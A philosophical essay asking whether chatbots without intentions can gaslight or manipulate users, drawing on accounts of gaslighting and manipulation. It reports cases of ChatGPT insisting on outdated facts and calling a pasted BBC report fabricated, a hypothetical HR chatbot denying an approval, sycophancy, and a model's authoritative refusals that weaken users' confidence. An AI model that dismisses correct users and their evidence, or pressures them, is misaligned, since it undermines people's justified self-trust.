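# Can AI Systems Without Intentions Gaslight or Manipulate Their Users?

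## What gaslighting and manipulation are, and why intention matters

Gaslighting is treating someone in a way that makes them, or tends to make them, distrust their own memory, perception or judgment without good reason. The word comes from a story about a husband who does this to his wife on purpose, and philosophers have mostly had people like him in mind. Chatbot users now apply the word to machines as well.

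In April 2026, the writer Abe Gurko was using ChatGPT to edit an article that called Zohran Mamdani the mayor of New York. ChatGPT objected that the mayor was Eric Adams. Gurko replied, correctly, that Mamdani had taken office on January 1, but ChatGPT repeated the mistake and told Gurko to check sources.

In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, Gurko (2026) had no doubt that the chatbot's behavior was gaslighting. Perhaps nothing is lost by using the word to describe how the quarrel felt. As an accusation, though, it normally implies an aim as well as an effect, and it identifies a culprit. If ChatGPT had no aim, the accusation blames something that cannot answer for what it did and draws attention away from the company that built and sold the product. But saying only that ChatGPT "made an error" leaves out that it told a person who was right that the confusion was theirs.

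### The play, the film and a definition

Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* opened in 1938, and George Cukor's film version followed in 1944. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, retells the film's plot. Gregory has murdered a famous singer for her jewels but failed to find them, so he marries her niece, Paula, and persuades her to live in the singer's house. When he secretly searches the attic, he lights the gas there, which dims the lamps in the rest of the house. Paula notices the dimming and hears footsteps, but Gregory tells her that she is imagining things, that she is overtired, and that her memory is going. He also makes it look as if she has stolen or hidden objects she never touched. He wants her to believe she is mad so that she will be out of his way.

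Spear points out that a gaslighter usually wants the victim to accept both a particular claim (here, that the lamps are steady) and a general one, that she can't judge such things. The general claim causes the lasting damage, because once Paula accepts it, Gregory can use it to win any later argument. In Gurko's quarrel, the wrong statement about Eric Adams was a particular claim, while the suggestion that Gurko was confused was closer to a general one.

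Most later work on gaslighting starts from a definition by the philosopher Kate Abramson. In a 2014 paper, quoted by McDonald (2024) in *Communicative Gaslighting*, she defines it as emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that their reactions, perceptions, memories or beliefs are "not just mistaken, but utterly without grounds". On this definition, the gaslighter must try to do this but need not be aware of it. Everyday usage also implies an attempt. Abramson (2024), in *On Gaslighting*, describes someone who goes beyond lying and sets out to drive another person crazy. Kirk-Giannini notes in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* that there are now several rival analyses, some of which require no aim to undermine anybody.

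### Manipulation and its neighbours

Under Abramson's definition, gaslighting is a kind of manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses a hypothetical case in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. If he gives her reasons and leaves her to weigh them, he persuades her. If he makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse, he coerces her. Between persuasion and coercion are tactics such as charming her, nagging her, making her feel guilty, or making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice, which the encyclopedia calls gaslighting.

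Deception overlaps with manipulation, but the two are not the same. To deceive someone is to trick them into a false belief, and many manipulators do this, as Iago does in Shakespeare's *Othello*. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can manipulate without deceiving, because the parent knows what is going on. Some philosophers treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works on beliefs, and allow for other kinds that work on feelings or willpower. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer has said something false, but that alone is neither deception nor manipulation.

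The boundaries of manipulation are blurry. If "getting round reason" is read strictly, almost nothing counts as manipulation, not even Irving's tactics, since none of them switches off Tonya's reasoning the way people imagine subliminal advertising would. A looser reading would include a gruesome anti-smoking picture that tells the viewer nothing new, which few people would call manipulative. Adding "or degrading" helps to cover guilt and nagging, which wear a person down openly, though hard cases remain. For chatbots, the contrast with persuasion is probably the most useful. If ChatGPT had shown a mistaken user a dated news report and let the user read it, that would have been persuasion, even if the user felt foolish afterwards.

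### Why another's word can damage self-trust

Epistemic self-trust is a person's reliance on their own ability to perceive, remember and judge ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). In *First Steps in an Epistemology of Collective Intellectual Self-Trust*, El Kassar (2022) calls this "intellectual self-trust" and says it consists of believing that one's faculties are working, feeling trust towards them, and acting accordingly. A person who has it can still have doubts, but she can stop doubting and form a view. It also varies by subject, so someone may trust her arithmetic completely but have no trust in her memory for faces.

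On the relational view, a person's self-trust depends partly on how others treat her judgment. Jones (2012), in *The politics of intellectual self-trust*, holds that self-trust is "created and sustained socially". Children come to rely on their own abilities as parents, teachers and friends confirm the results. Jones calls this "seconding", in a passage that El Kassar quotes, and thinks that adults still need it. On a competing view, everyone starts life with some self-trust, but El Kassar replies that other people would still have to foster and maintain it.

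If confirmation can build self-trust, then persistent denial from a trusted source can undermine it. Spear argues that Gregory's denials affect Paula only because she considers him a reliable judge of how things are. If a stranger had told her that the lamps were steady, she would merely have found him odd. When her husband says it, she has to doubt either him or herself.

This mechanism requires a listener who trusts the source, but the source need not be a person or want anything. Some users trust chatbots a great deal. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports how people responded to "dark patterns", design features that steer users in ways they might not choose, in large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). A few participants questioned their own judgment before the model's. One, who rated their own knowledge of AI at one out of five, would have believed a flattering reply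 that placed them in the top one or two per cent with no real evidence. Another took a possibly biased suggestion for "objective fact".

Gurko had used ChatGPT for two years and found that it always corrected itself, but came away from this exchange trusting it less. Gurko knew who the mayor was and never wavered. The exchange might still fit the definition of gaslighting, since treatment that tends to produce self-distrust can fail to do so in a given case. But it is a weak example of the harm. A better example would be a user with a poor memory arguing about something harder to look up.

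### Intentions and intentional states

An intention is a state of aiming at a result that guides what one does. Philosophers also use the broader term "intentional state", which includes any belief, desire, fear or other state that is about something. Gregory's belief that the jewels are in the attic and his desire for them are intentional states, but they are not intentions. His plan to make Paula think she is mad is an intention, and it is the one that matters for the charge of gaslighting.

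The wider notion is easily mistaken for the narrower one. Suppose researchers found something inside a chatbot that worked like a belief that Eric Adams is mayor. That would be, at most, an intentional state. It would not settle whether the chatbot aimed at anything, let alone at a user's self-doubt. Even foreseeing a result is not the same as aiming at it. A doctor who tells a patient that her memory is failing may know that the patient will trust herself less afterwards, and be sorry about it.

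Whether a system acted with intent depends on which intention we mean. McDonald distinguishes the intention to misrepresent something from the intention to undermine the listener, and requires only the first for the central kind of gaslighting. For example, a man may falsely insist that he never made a promise and that his partner must have misremembered. He may only want to avoid an argument, but she may still end up doubting her memory.

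Aims also matter in practice because they help predict what happens next. If a neighbour had confirmed that the lamps were dimming, Gregory would presumably have looked for another way to unsettle Paula. A fault with no aim behind it should stop when somebody fixes it. One of Gurko's readers asked ChatGPT about the same subject and got the same wrong answer. ChatGPT corrected itself when the reader told it to search for the latest information, so the error looks like a fault.

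*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a user's long dispute with ChatGPT over whether US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The capture had happened, but ChatGPT denied it and invited the user to provide a source. When the user listed news organisations that had covered it, ChatGPT replied that a list proved nothing and asked for an actual article. The user pasted in a BBC report, and ChatGPT judged it fabricated or corrupted, partly because spaces were missing from the byline. A person who behaved like this would seem determined to win. But a system that relied heavily on out-of-date text and its own earlier replies could produce the same transcript without any aim, so the transcript alone cannot show whether ChatGPT had one.

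### How a chatbot is made

A developer makes a chatbot in stages. It first trains a large neural network on an enormous amount of human text, repeatedly adjusting the network to get better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. This gives the model its fluency and much of its information, up to the date the text ends. The developer then trains the model further on ratings or other rewards. People, or other models in their place, compare possible answers, or a program checks whether code works, and the training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A deployer, often the same company, then offers the model to users in a product, with standing instructions and tools such as web search. Because people tend to like being agreed with, training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers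 less accurate.

Sycophancy is behind many of the more alarming reports about chatbots. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues examined 17 reported cases of AI-fuelled "psychotic thinking". Morrin told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that chatbots can mirror a user's beliefs and build on them with little or no disagreement. Gurko's chatbot did the opposite and kept disagreeing. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, compares such misplaced confidence to the behaviour of an uncooperative human speaker, but without any intent to deceive.

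The cause may also lie in the product around the model. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes an earlier version of the Maduro dispute. Hours after the raid, ChatGPT told *Wired* that no capture had taken place. Two days later, it gave researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism the right answer to the same question because this time it searched the web. The company is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. More likely, the automatic process that determines when a question needs a search triggered one only the second time.

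### Three questions and an order for answering them

A user who says "ChatGPT gaslit me" answers three questions at once: whether the user was wronged, whether the system did it, and who is responsible. The usual reply is that a chatbot is only a program. People who say this tend to answer all three questions too, reasoning that the chatbot had no intention, so there was no wrong, so nobody is to blame, but neither step follows.

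The wrong at issue is epistemic, meaning that it is done to someone as a knower. Spear takes gaslighting to be a clear case of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice. Losing some self-trust is not in itself an epistemic wrong. For example, a person with a failing memory who learns to write things down has a good reason to trust their memory less. A person can also be wronged even if the thing that harmed them did nothing wrong. If a company knowingly sells a faulty blood-pressure monitor, we blame the company rather than the monitor for wronging the buyer.

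Even among humans, McDonald observes, if people can gaslight in good faith, as some philosophers believe, then some gaslighters may not meet the ordinary conditions for blame. With chatbots, responsibility might also fall on the company or the user. *Wired* described the wrong answers about Maduro as "expected behavior" and reminded readers that chatbots are often stuck in the past. Columbia Journalism Review objected that this shifts responsibility to users, who cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a search takes place. On this argument, a company that advertises live search and then fails to run one on a plain question about the news has sold a defective product. The argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT has intentions.

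Someone judging a case can therefore ask the questions in the following order, continuing even if the answer to either of the first two is "no".

1. Does the charge, whether of gaslighting or of manipulation, require an intention?
2. Does this system have an intention, and if so, to do what?
3. What in its training or in the product explains the behaviour?
4. What happened to the user's beliefs and self-trust?
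5. Did institutions or social arrangements contribute to the harm?
6. Who answers for it, morally and in law?

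## Deciding whether gaslighting requires an intention

Some philosophers hold that gaslighting requires trying to undermine someone. Others drop that requirement, but they still wrote their definitions for speakers who mean what they say and have beliefs about it. A chatbot may lack all of these mental states, so it helps to check which ones each account requires.

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), a catalogue of ways generative AI can threaten people's privacy, includes a hypothetical case in which a human resources chatbot tells an employee that she can have her holiday and later denies having said so. The framework lists this under manipulation, intentional or not, and describes the effect on the employee as "gaslighting". Unlike Gurko, who could look up the mayor's name, the employee may have only her memory of the conversation to go on.

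### Accounts that require an aim

Abramson's definition requires that the gaslighter be trying, "consciously or not", and it includes a view of what gaslighters want. As Spear explains it, they cannot tolerate disagreement from certain people, such as friends or lovers, and they try to leave those people with no position from which to disagree. One of Abramson's main examples is from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*. Pat, a golfer, has just narrowly lost a tournament, and her fiancé, Collier, would like her to give up her career and marry him. He suggests that she has worked long enough, asks her to let him take charge, and ends the conversation by opening his newspaper. Abramson thinks that Collier is making a demand rather than offering evidence, and that he pushes Pat to give in by hinting that she might lose him.

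The HR chatbot would gaslight the employee in this sense only if it were trying to leave her unable to contradict it and had some hold over her. It would not have to be aware of trying, so the familiar reply that chatbots aren't conscious doesn't settle the matter, at least on Abramson's account. But Abramson explains trying without awareness by "basic or underlying desires", and McDonald objects that such desires are hard to discover, both for observers and for the people who have them. It is unclear whether a chatbot has any such desires.

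Spear agrees with Abramson about the gaslighter's goal but not about the means, since Gregory gives Paula evidence, though he has made it up. Spear adds that anyone who tells another person that she has misread a situation is tacitly claiming to see it better. When two friends split a restaurant bill and get different answers, each can wonder who made the mistake. But Paula and Gregory disagree about whether Paula is fit to judge at all, and she can't check this without using the faculties he has called into question. Gaslighting imitates cases in which the right response is to give way, such as when a close friend points out a run of memory lapses that may be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease.

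Everything that Spear describes from the victim's side could happen to the HR employee. Her memory conflicts with what the chatbot tells her, so she must trust one of them less. But the chatbot may lack the goal that Spear's account requires of a gaslighter. If so, the account implies that she would experience what a victim of gaslighting does, although nobody had gaslit her. This is coherent, just as someone who drops a wallet down a drain suffers the same loss as someone whose wallet is stolen.

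Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, distinguishes two kinds of gaslighting, one of which is manipulative. In her example of manipulative gaslighting, Norm is always late to meet his friend Robin. When Robin complains, Norm denies it and says that Robin is too sensitive, and after many such arguments Robin begins to think Norm may be right. Norm sidesteps the evidence and displaces the issue by blaming the complaint on a defect in Robin. Stark allows that Norm may not realise what he is doing, but insists that a manipulator always has an aim.

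Stark defines her other kind, epistemic gaslighting, as unintentional because it is a form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word too little credit. For example, Victoria, a trans woman, tells Susan that a colleague kept using the wrong pronouns for her. Susan isn't trying to do anything to Victoria, but she refuses to believe her because she thinks of trans women as overly emotional.

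Few of the reported chatbot cases would count as epistemic gaslighting. It requires a prejudice about the speaker's social identity, and the speaker must be reporting a harm or wrong done to her. Gurko was only reporting who the mayor was. A chatbot that doubted women's accounts of harassment more readily than men's would be a better candidate, and researchers could check for this by changing only the name in a complaint.

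Stark also holds that people with decent evidence for their claims aren't engaged in manipulative gaslighting. If a bug in Norm's calendar shows his meetings with Robin as starting later than they do, he can wrongly insist that he was on time without gaslighting Robin. A chatbot whose training text ends before some event is in a similar position, but the excuse no longer applies once the user supplies newer evidence. When ChatGPT received a BBC report of Maduro's capture and judged it fabricated, its response looked just like sidestepping, but Stark would count it as manipulative gaslighting only if there were an aim behind it.

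### The graduate student

In 2010, a woman wrote on the blog *What Is It Like to Be a Woman in Philosophy?* that she had changed fields in graduate school after a long series of small incidents. When she told her fellow students that she felt ostracised or ignored because of her gender, they asked for examples. They then went through her examples one at a time to "demonstrate" that she had misinterpreted what happened or overreacted. Abramson treats this as a central case of gaslighting, and most later writers agree.

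*Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Hill 2024) quotes a passage in which Kirk-Giannini uses the case against Abramson. First, the blog post contains nothing about what the other students intended, yet readers recognise the gaslighting immediately, so their judgment doesn't seem to depend on the students' intentions. Second, readers still judge it to be gaslighting when Kirk-Giannini fills in the story so that the students have no wish to subvert or control her. In a later paper, *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggests that they might argue with her out of sheer contrarianism.

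The inference from silence is weak by itself. An intentionalist can reply that readers assume the usual motive without noticing, much as they assume that a character who slips powder into a drink means harm. Filling in the story answers this reply. Abramson could still say that the contrarian students unknowingly want to stop the woman complaining, but that seems to attribute a motive to them because the theory requires one. It is more natural to accept that they gaslit her without aiming to. Podosky (2021), in *Gaslighting, First- and Second-Order*, also accepts unintentional cases, especially where people disagree about which concept applies.

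Kirk-Giannini points out a practical problem too. If gaslighting has to be manipulative, nobody can establish that a person is a gaslighter without proving something about that person's intentions, which is rarely possible. When colleagues dismiss a woman's account of sexual harassment, she faces the same choice and the same possible harm whatever they intended.

*Workplace gaslighting*, a paper on organisations, takes a position that sounds similar but treats intentionality, conscious or not, as inherent in gaslighting. It adds that an investigator can identify the behaviour without any evidence of intent. That rule is sensible for supervisors, because everyone grants that they have aims. Whether a chatbot has any aims is disputed, so an investigator can't assume that it does.

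The graduate student's case is good evidence that gaslighting doesn't require an aim to undermine anyone, but it too has a limit. Though her fellow students lack that aim, they have beliefs about her examples, mean what they say, and could have listened to her. The case is therefore no evidence about whether a speaker without a mind can gaslight.

### Kirk-Giannini's four conditions

Kirk-Giannini's own account starts from the choice that faces the wife in Hamilton's play. If she believes her husband, she must conclude that something is seriously wrong with her ability to tell what is going on around her. If she doesn't, she must conclude that he is not to be trusted, which will probably destroy the marriage. His 2023 paper turns this dilemma into a definition. A speaker gaslights a hearer about some claim if and only if:

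1. the speaker intentionally communicates the claim to the hearer;
2. the hearer knows, and the speaker is in a position to know, that if the claim is true, then she has good reason to believe that she lacks basic epistemic competence in some area;
3. the speaker does not believe the claim both correctly and on grounds good enough for knowledge, and does not believe in that way that she lacks the competence either;
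4. the hearer gives significant weight to the speaker's word.

The intention to communicate is a modest requirement. Gregory has to mean to tell Paula that the lamps are steady, which a man talking in his sleep would not. His claim doesn't mention Paula's mind, but both of them can work out that if it is true, she is seeing things. The knowledge requirement exempts a doctor who rightly tells a patient that her memory is failing, but not someone who is honestly mistaken, however good his evidence, because his belief is false. Kirk-Giannini is stricter here than Stark, who excuses Norm when his calendar is wrong. The last condition excludes speakers whose word the hearer would dismiss.

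The word "basic" was meant to exclude ordinary disagreement. If one palaeontologist tells another that her theory about the extinction of the dinosaurs is implausible, he isn't gaslighting her. Kirk-Giannini originally explained this by saying that palaeontology, unlike seeing or remembering, is not a basic competence.

Hill's counterexample is a new version of the graduate student's story, in which the student, Paula, supports her complaint with complicated statistics. Her peers know that she is right, but they tell her that women, though they have all the basic competences, are incapable of advanced statistical reasoning. She begins to wonder whether they are right. Since advanced statistics is not a basic competence, the 2023 definition implies that nobody has gaslit her, which is hard to believe. Hill also uses Kirk-Giannini's method against him. If the blog post's failure to mention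 intentions shows that they don't matter, then its failure to mention which competence the students attacked shows that this doesn't matter either.

Kirk-Giannini accepted the counterexample and in July 2025 removed "basic" from the definition. To exclude ordinary disagreement, he now relies on how strongly a claim challenges the hearer's competence. The challenge is strong if the claim, were it true, would be good evidence that she lacks that competence. "Women can't do advanced statistics" is a strong challenge to Paula because it entails that she can't. "Your theory about the dinosaurs is implausible" is not a strong challenge, because excellent palaeontologists are often wrong about such things. If the peers had said only that Paula must have made a statistical mistake this time, Kirk-Giannini thinks it would be better to call them bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense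 of people who don't care whether what they say is true.

In simple perception, by contrast, a single claim is enough. If someone is looking at a large yellow vase in good light and another person tries to convince her that it is blue, one claim suffices because someone with working eyes wouldn't make that mistake even once. The revision also addresses another of Hill's worries, that Paula might be gaslighting her peers simply by standing by her own account, because her claim that they are wrong about these incidents isn't a strong sign that they can't do statistics.

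Kirk-Giannini leaves open what makes a challenge strong, but the idea is still fairly useful for distinguishing chatbot errors. A chatbot that wrongly finds a gap in a user's proof gives her little reason to think that she can't do mathematics. The HR chatbot's denial is closer to the vase case. People misremember messages more often than they mistake yellow for blue, but an employee who clearly remembers reading an approval but comes to believe there never was one has some reason to worry about her memory.

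### Function and success

The HR chatbot closely fits McDonald's category of communicative gaslighting, in which someone misrepresents what words meant or did, in a way that functions to undermine the target's confidence that she can use and understand language. In George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, the pigs have moved into the farmhouse beds and secretly added "with sheets" to the commandment against sleeping in a bed. Squealer then tells the other animals that a bed merely means a place to sleep, and that a pile of straw counts as a bed. A speaker can also misdescribe what he did with his words, by passing off an order as a request or a serious request as a joke.

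The HR chatbot might do something similar by replying that it had only explained the holiday policy and had never approved anything. If the employee had correctly read its earlier message as an approval, this reply would push her to doubt whether she can understand a plain message. For McDonald, though, it would be gaslighting only if the chatbot misrepresented the exchange intentionally. On this account, people can't gaslight by accident, and presumably neither can machines. Many chatbot errors would not meet this requirement, although it is weaker than Abramson's because the chatbot would need only something like an intention to state a falsehood, not an intention to undermine the employee's sanity.

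Function is also harder to define for machines than for people. Accusations like "you're paranoid" typically make people doubt themselves, and we can see this without asking what any particular speaker wants. But a machine's function might mean what its designers built it to do, what its training rewarded, or merely what its output tends to do to people. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses the word in the last and loosest sense (RLHF is training on human ratings). The paper describes a model that earns a user's trust by giving detailed, competent answers on most subjects, but declines to engage in certain areas and justifies this with an air of authority. It argues that this pattern can weaken users' confidence in their own criticisms of the company or its policies, and that it has a "functional resemblance" to gaslighting. "Resemblance"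 is the right word because a pattern can have this effect without anyone having designed or rewarded it for that purpose.

Rosenhagen (2026), in *Gaslighting as Normative Manipulation*, again classifies gaslighting as a form of manipulation and offers an account described in the subtitle as "a norm-relative success account". Philosophers call "persuade" a success verb because you haven't persuaded someone until they agree, whereas you can urge someone without any effect. If gaslighting is a success in this sense, it must produce some result. Measuring success by the speaker's own goals would make intention a requirement again, while measuring it by a norm might allow for gaslighting without an aim.

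*Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, a systematic review, also favours requiring a result. It argues that tactics such as questioning someone's perceptions are not gaslighting unless they affect the victim, for example by making her doubt herself, because otherwise the definition would include mere disagreement or dismissal. Stark instead identifies gaslighting with the behaviour, whether or not it works. If gaslighting strictly requires a result, ChatGPT did not gaslight Gurko, who never wavered. That seems a fair description of what happened to Gurko, but the requirement seems a poor rule for judging a product with hundreds of millions of users, since it would mean waiting for each of them to be harmed. A company could measure a product's tendency to cause unwarranted self-doubt before releasing it.

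### Applying the four conditions to a chatbot

Kirk-Giannini's account has the weakest requirements for the speaker's motives of those discussed so far, so it is the most promising one to apply to the HR chatbot. He did not propose the application below or the amendments it leads to, and he might reject them.

The dilemmatic account doesn't require an aim to undermine someone, but it does require intentional communication, and a chatbot may have neither intention. If the chatbot means nothing by its words, it doesn't intentionally communicate anything, so the definition rules out gaslighting before we consider what the chatbot did to the employee.

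It works better to judge what a system communicates from the hearer's side than to treat the employer as the speaker. A company that puts a chatbot in charge of holiday requests does intend employees to take its answers as the company's own, but nobody there meant to tell this employee that she had imagined an approval, and the definition concerns that particular claim. We can instead say that a system communicates a claim if it produces a statement in reply to someone who can reasonably take it as an answer. The drawback is that gaslighting is then no longer something only agents do. The words "in reply" exclude a broken clock, which doesn't contradict anybody's account of the day, but they might not exclude a ticket machine that repeatedly rejects a passenger's valid card as expired.

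Kirk-Giannini also requires the speaker to be in a position to know what the claim implies about the hearer. Strictly, something that knows nothing is never in that position, but we can instead ask whether the system had the information a person would need to know this, without asking whether it understood that information. This substitution makes little difference here, because the employee has written that she remembers the approval, and any person who read her messages would see what a denial implies about her memory.

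The requirement that the speaker lack knowledge is much harder to adapt. It is meant to keep people who correct others on good grounds from counting as gaslighters, and it relies on their beliefs to do so. The doctor is not gaslighting her patient because she believes, correctly and on good evidence, that the patient's memory is failing. A chatbot without beliefs cannot know that what it says is true, so it meets this requirement every time it produces a sentence.

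Suppose the employee is the one who is wrong. She remembers the chatbot approving a holiday starting Thursday, but it approved one starting Friday. The chatbot checks the log and shows her the entry. She trusts it, and is shaken to find that she misremembered such a clear exchange. Once we loosen the requirements about communicating and being in a position to know, this case meets all four conditions, so the chatbot counts as having gaslit her, even though it told her the truth and showed her the evidence.

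Under the original definition, nothing a system with neither intentions nor beliefs does can count as gaslighting, while under the loosened one, it gaslights whenever it seriously challenges the competence of a user who trusts it. Neither result depends on whether the chatbot was right, but a usable definition has to account for that.

The simplest amendment is to require the claim to be false. This counts the chatbot that denied a real approval as gaslighting, but not the one that showed the log. However, it also excludes a chatbot that is right by luck, such as one that denies the approval without access to the log when the employee did misremember. It would have made the same denial if her memory had been perfect, so the denial gave her no good reason to distrust herself. Kirk-Giannini's definition would not exempt a person who guessed in this way, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge.

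A better version would replace the speaker's belief with the support for the statement. On this version, a chatbot is not gaslighting if its claim is true and comes from evidence or a method that would give knowledge to a person who relied on it. Kirk-Giannini's separate exception for speakers who know that the hearer lacks the competence would need the same change. This support is easier to test in chatbots than in people, because engineers can rerun the conversation with a different entry in the log and see whether the answer changes. If the chatbot denies the approval whatever the log contains, its denial is not based on the log.

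This amendment has problems too. Someone must decide which method to assess, as ChatGPT's conflicting answers about the Maduro raid show. "ChatGPT answering a question about the news" might be fairly reliable overall, while "ChatGPT answering a question about yesterday's news without searching" is very unreliable. The narrower description seems fairer because it fits what the user was relying on. But users usually can't see enough to apply it, so they would depend on the company's records. The amendment also counts a chatbot as gaslighting when it faithfully repeats a mistake a manager made in the log. That would be harsh on a person, but it matters less for a chatbot, as long as nobody takes it to mean the chatbot is to blame.

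In an unpublished part of a draft of *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, Hill instead proposes removing the knowledge requirement and accepting that gaslighting happens all the time, including in ordinary arguments between equals about politics or religion. The draft compares this to discovering that every sip of coffee from a copper mug somehow caused the death of a child on the other side of the world. In that case, Hill argues, we should conclude that killing was more common than we thought, rather than change the definition of killing.

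The analogy fails because the harms differ. Hill borrows an example from Kirk-Giannini in which two people work out a 25 per cent tip on a $100 bill. One correctly gets $25. The other knows this is right but says $35, and the first person seriously wonders whether she can still do simple sums. Kirk-Giannini accepts that this is gaslighting because its characteristic harm is leading people to believe *falsely* that they are defective thinkers. Hill endorses this reasoning, but the proposed definition does not require the belief to be false. The coffee drinker's victim is dead either way, but a patient who learns the truth about her failing memory has not suffered the harm of gaslighting.

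Such a wide definition would also make the word less useful. *Are you gaslighting me?* notes that people who have the concept of gaslighting may still suffer from it but can at least name the practice as unjust. They would lose that ability if the word applied equally to well-founded corrections. The definition would be a poor guide for developers too, since the surest way to build a chatbot that never gaslights anyone in Hill's sense would be to build one that never contradicts its users.

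The requirement that the hearer give weight to the speaker's word needs no change, because it concerns only the user. *The Siren Song of LLMs* attributes some participants' unquestioning trust to high initial confidence in AI combined with low confidence in their own understanding of how it works. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the European Union's rule requiring chatbot providers to disclose that users are dealing with AI may deepen users' trust, so it is no defence that the user knew she was dealing with a machine.

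With these changes, gaslighting requires no intention of any kind, so the HR chatbot that denied a real approval did gaslight an employee who trusted it. But "it gaslit her" then no longer implies that the gaslighter did anything blameworthy. Most people still take the word to imply malice like Gregory's, so anyone who uses it in the amended sense should say so. Those who object to losing the implication of blame can keep Abramson's or McDonald's definition and say instead that the chatbot undermined the employee's self-trust without good reason, which describes the same events.

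### What it costs to disbelieve a chatbot

In Kirk-Giannini's description of the dilemma, a victim who rejects the gaslighter's word has to live with the consequences of deciding that the gaslighter is unreliable, manipulative or even malicious. His four conditions leave this out. A person can give weight to a source without having anything to lose by rejecting it. For example, a hiker may trust a weather forecast completely and still feel no distress on deciding that it is wrong.

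Many quarrels with chatbots are like that. Gurko was no doubt annoyed to find ChatGPT unreliable, but could close the window without hurting anyone's feelings or ending a marriage. A user in this position has a disagreement to resolve but not much of a dilemma.

Other users have more at stake because they could lose a friendship with the chatbot, even if that friendship is one-sided. Research on Replika, an app that its maker markets as an "AI friend", found that people became attached to the chatbot if they felt that it gave them emotional support, encouragement and security. *Manipulation and the AI Act* adds that some consider it a friend even though they know that it isn't human. For such a user, deciding that the chatbot is wrong about what she said last night, or about how her family treats her, may feel much like deciding that a friend is lying.

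A user can also have something to lose by doubting a chatbot she feels no affection for. If she has relied on it for her medical questions, her tax return and her children's homework, she can't easily decide that it invents things without having to reconsider everything she has accepted from it. Spear's account of the victim's position allows for this, because the victim stands to lose a source she treats as an authority. If the dilemma has to be interpersonal, chatbots can create it mainly for users who are attached to them. If any serious loss is enough, the dilemma is much more common, but we then have to accept that a trusted encyclopaedia could put its readers in a similar position.

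The HR employee would find it hard to dispute the chatbot's account because the chatbot represents her employer. She is not attached to it and may not rely on it for anything else, but disputing its account means challenging the company's version of events, perhaps with no copy of the conversation and no other way to book a holiday. This puts a real relationship between people at risk, even if the chatbot has no part in it. Her employer could remove most of the difficulty by letting her see the log or talk to a manager.

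## Deciding whether manipulation requires an intention

Suppose an employee asks an HR chatbot for a week off in August. It replies that her team will be short-staffed, that two colleagues have already given up their own holidays, and that she surely wouldn't want to let them down. The facts about the team are true, and nothing in the message makes her doubt her memory, but it pressures her. She feels guilty and withdraws her request. If her manager had written the message, most people would call it manipulative. Whether a chatbot can manipulate her by sending it depends on what manipulation requires of the manipulator.

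If manipulation requires an aim, then gaslighting does too, on any account that treats it as a kind of manipulation. Anyone who prefers the amended definition, on which a chatbot can gaslight without intending anything, would then have to say that some gaslighting isn't manipulation.

### Accounts that look at the manipulator's mind

The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a fairly low bar for manipulation. She requires "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning that the manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. He need not be aware of this aim or want the other person to reason badly. A manager who sent the August message while thinking only about staffing could therefore count as manipulative. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever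 and Michaelson, reports that most philosophers similarly require an intention, conscious or not, and too little concern for the target as an agent, meaning someone who makes her own decisions.

Kate Manne's example of Joan shows how little awareness manipulation might involve. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. In Manne's telling, the gifts look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Manne thinks people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. A stricter theorist could deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but the encyclopedia points out that a demanding theory would also have trouble with small children, who can be manipulative without being capable of a complicated plan.

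These cases don't show that a chatbot without aims can manipulate its users. Joan may not know what she is doing, but it is natural to explain her gifts by her wish for attention, and a child who sulks wants something. Without that wish, it is unclear why anyone would call the gifts manipulative. Recklessness also seems to require a mind, since a reckless person disregards a risk that he could have taken into account. Like Abramson's account of gaslighting, these cases allow for a manipulator who is unaware of his aim, but not for one who has no aim.

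*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a more demanding definition, on which manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by asking herself what was affecting her decision. For example, someone who wants his partner to clean the house might falsely say that his mother is coming to visit. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are usually open. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel "played".

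Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the *use* of information technology to influence people in this way, which makes the technology a tool that somebody uses. One of their examples is a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could tell when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. The definition would fit well if an advertiser had used it to time a sales pitch, but it fits less well when a system finds the vulnerable moment by itself and nobody at the company knows.

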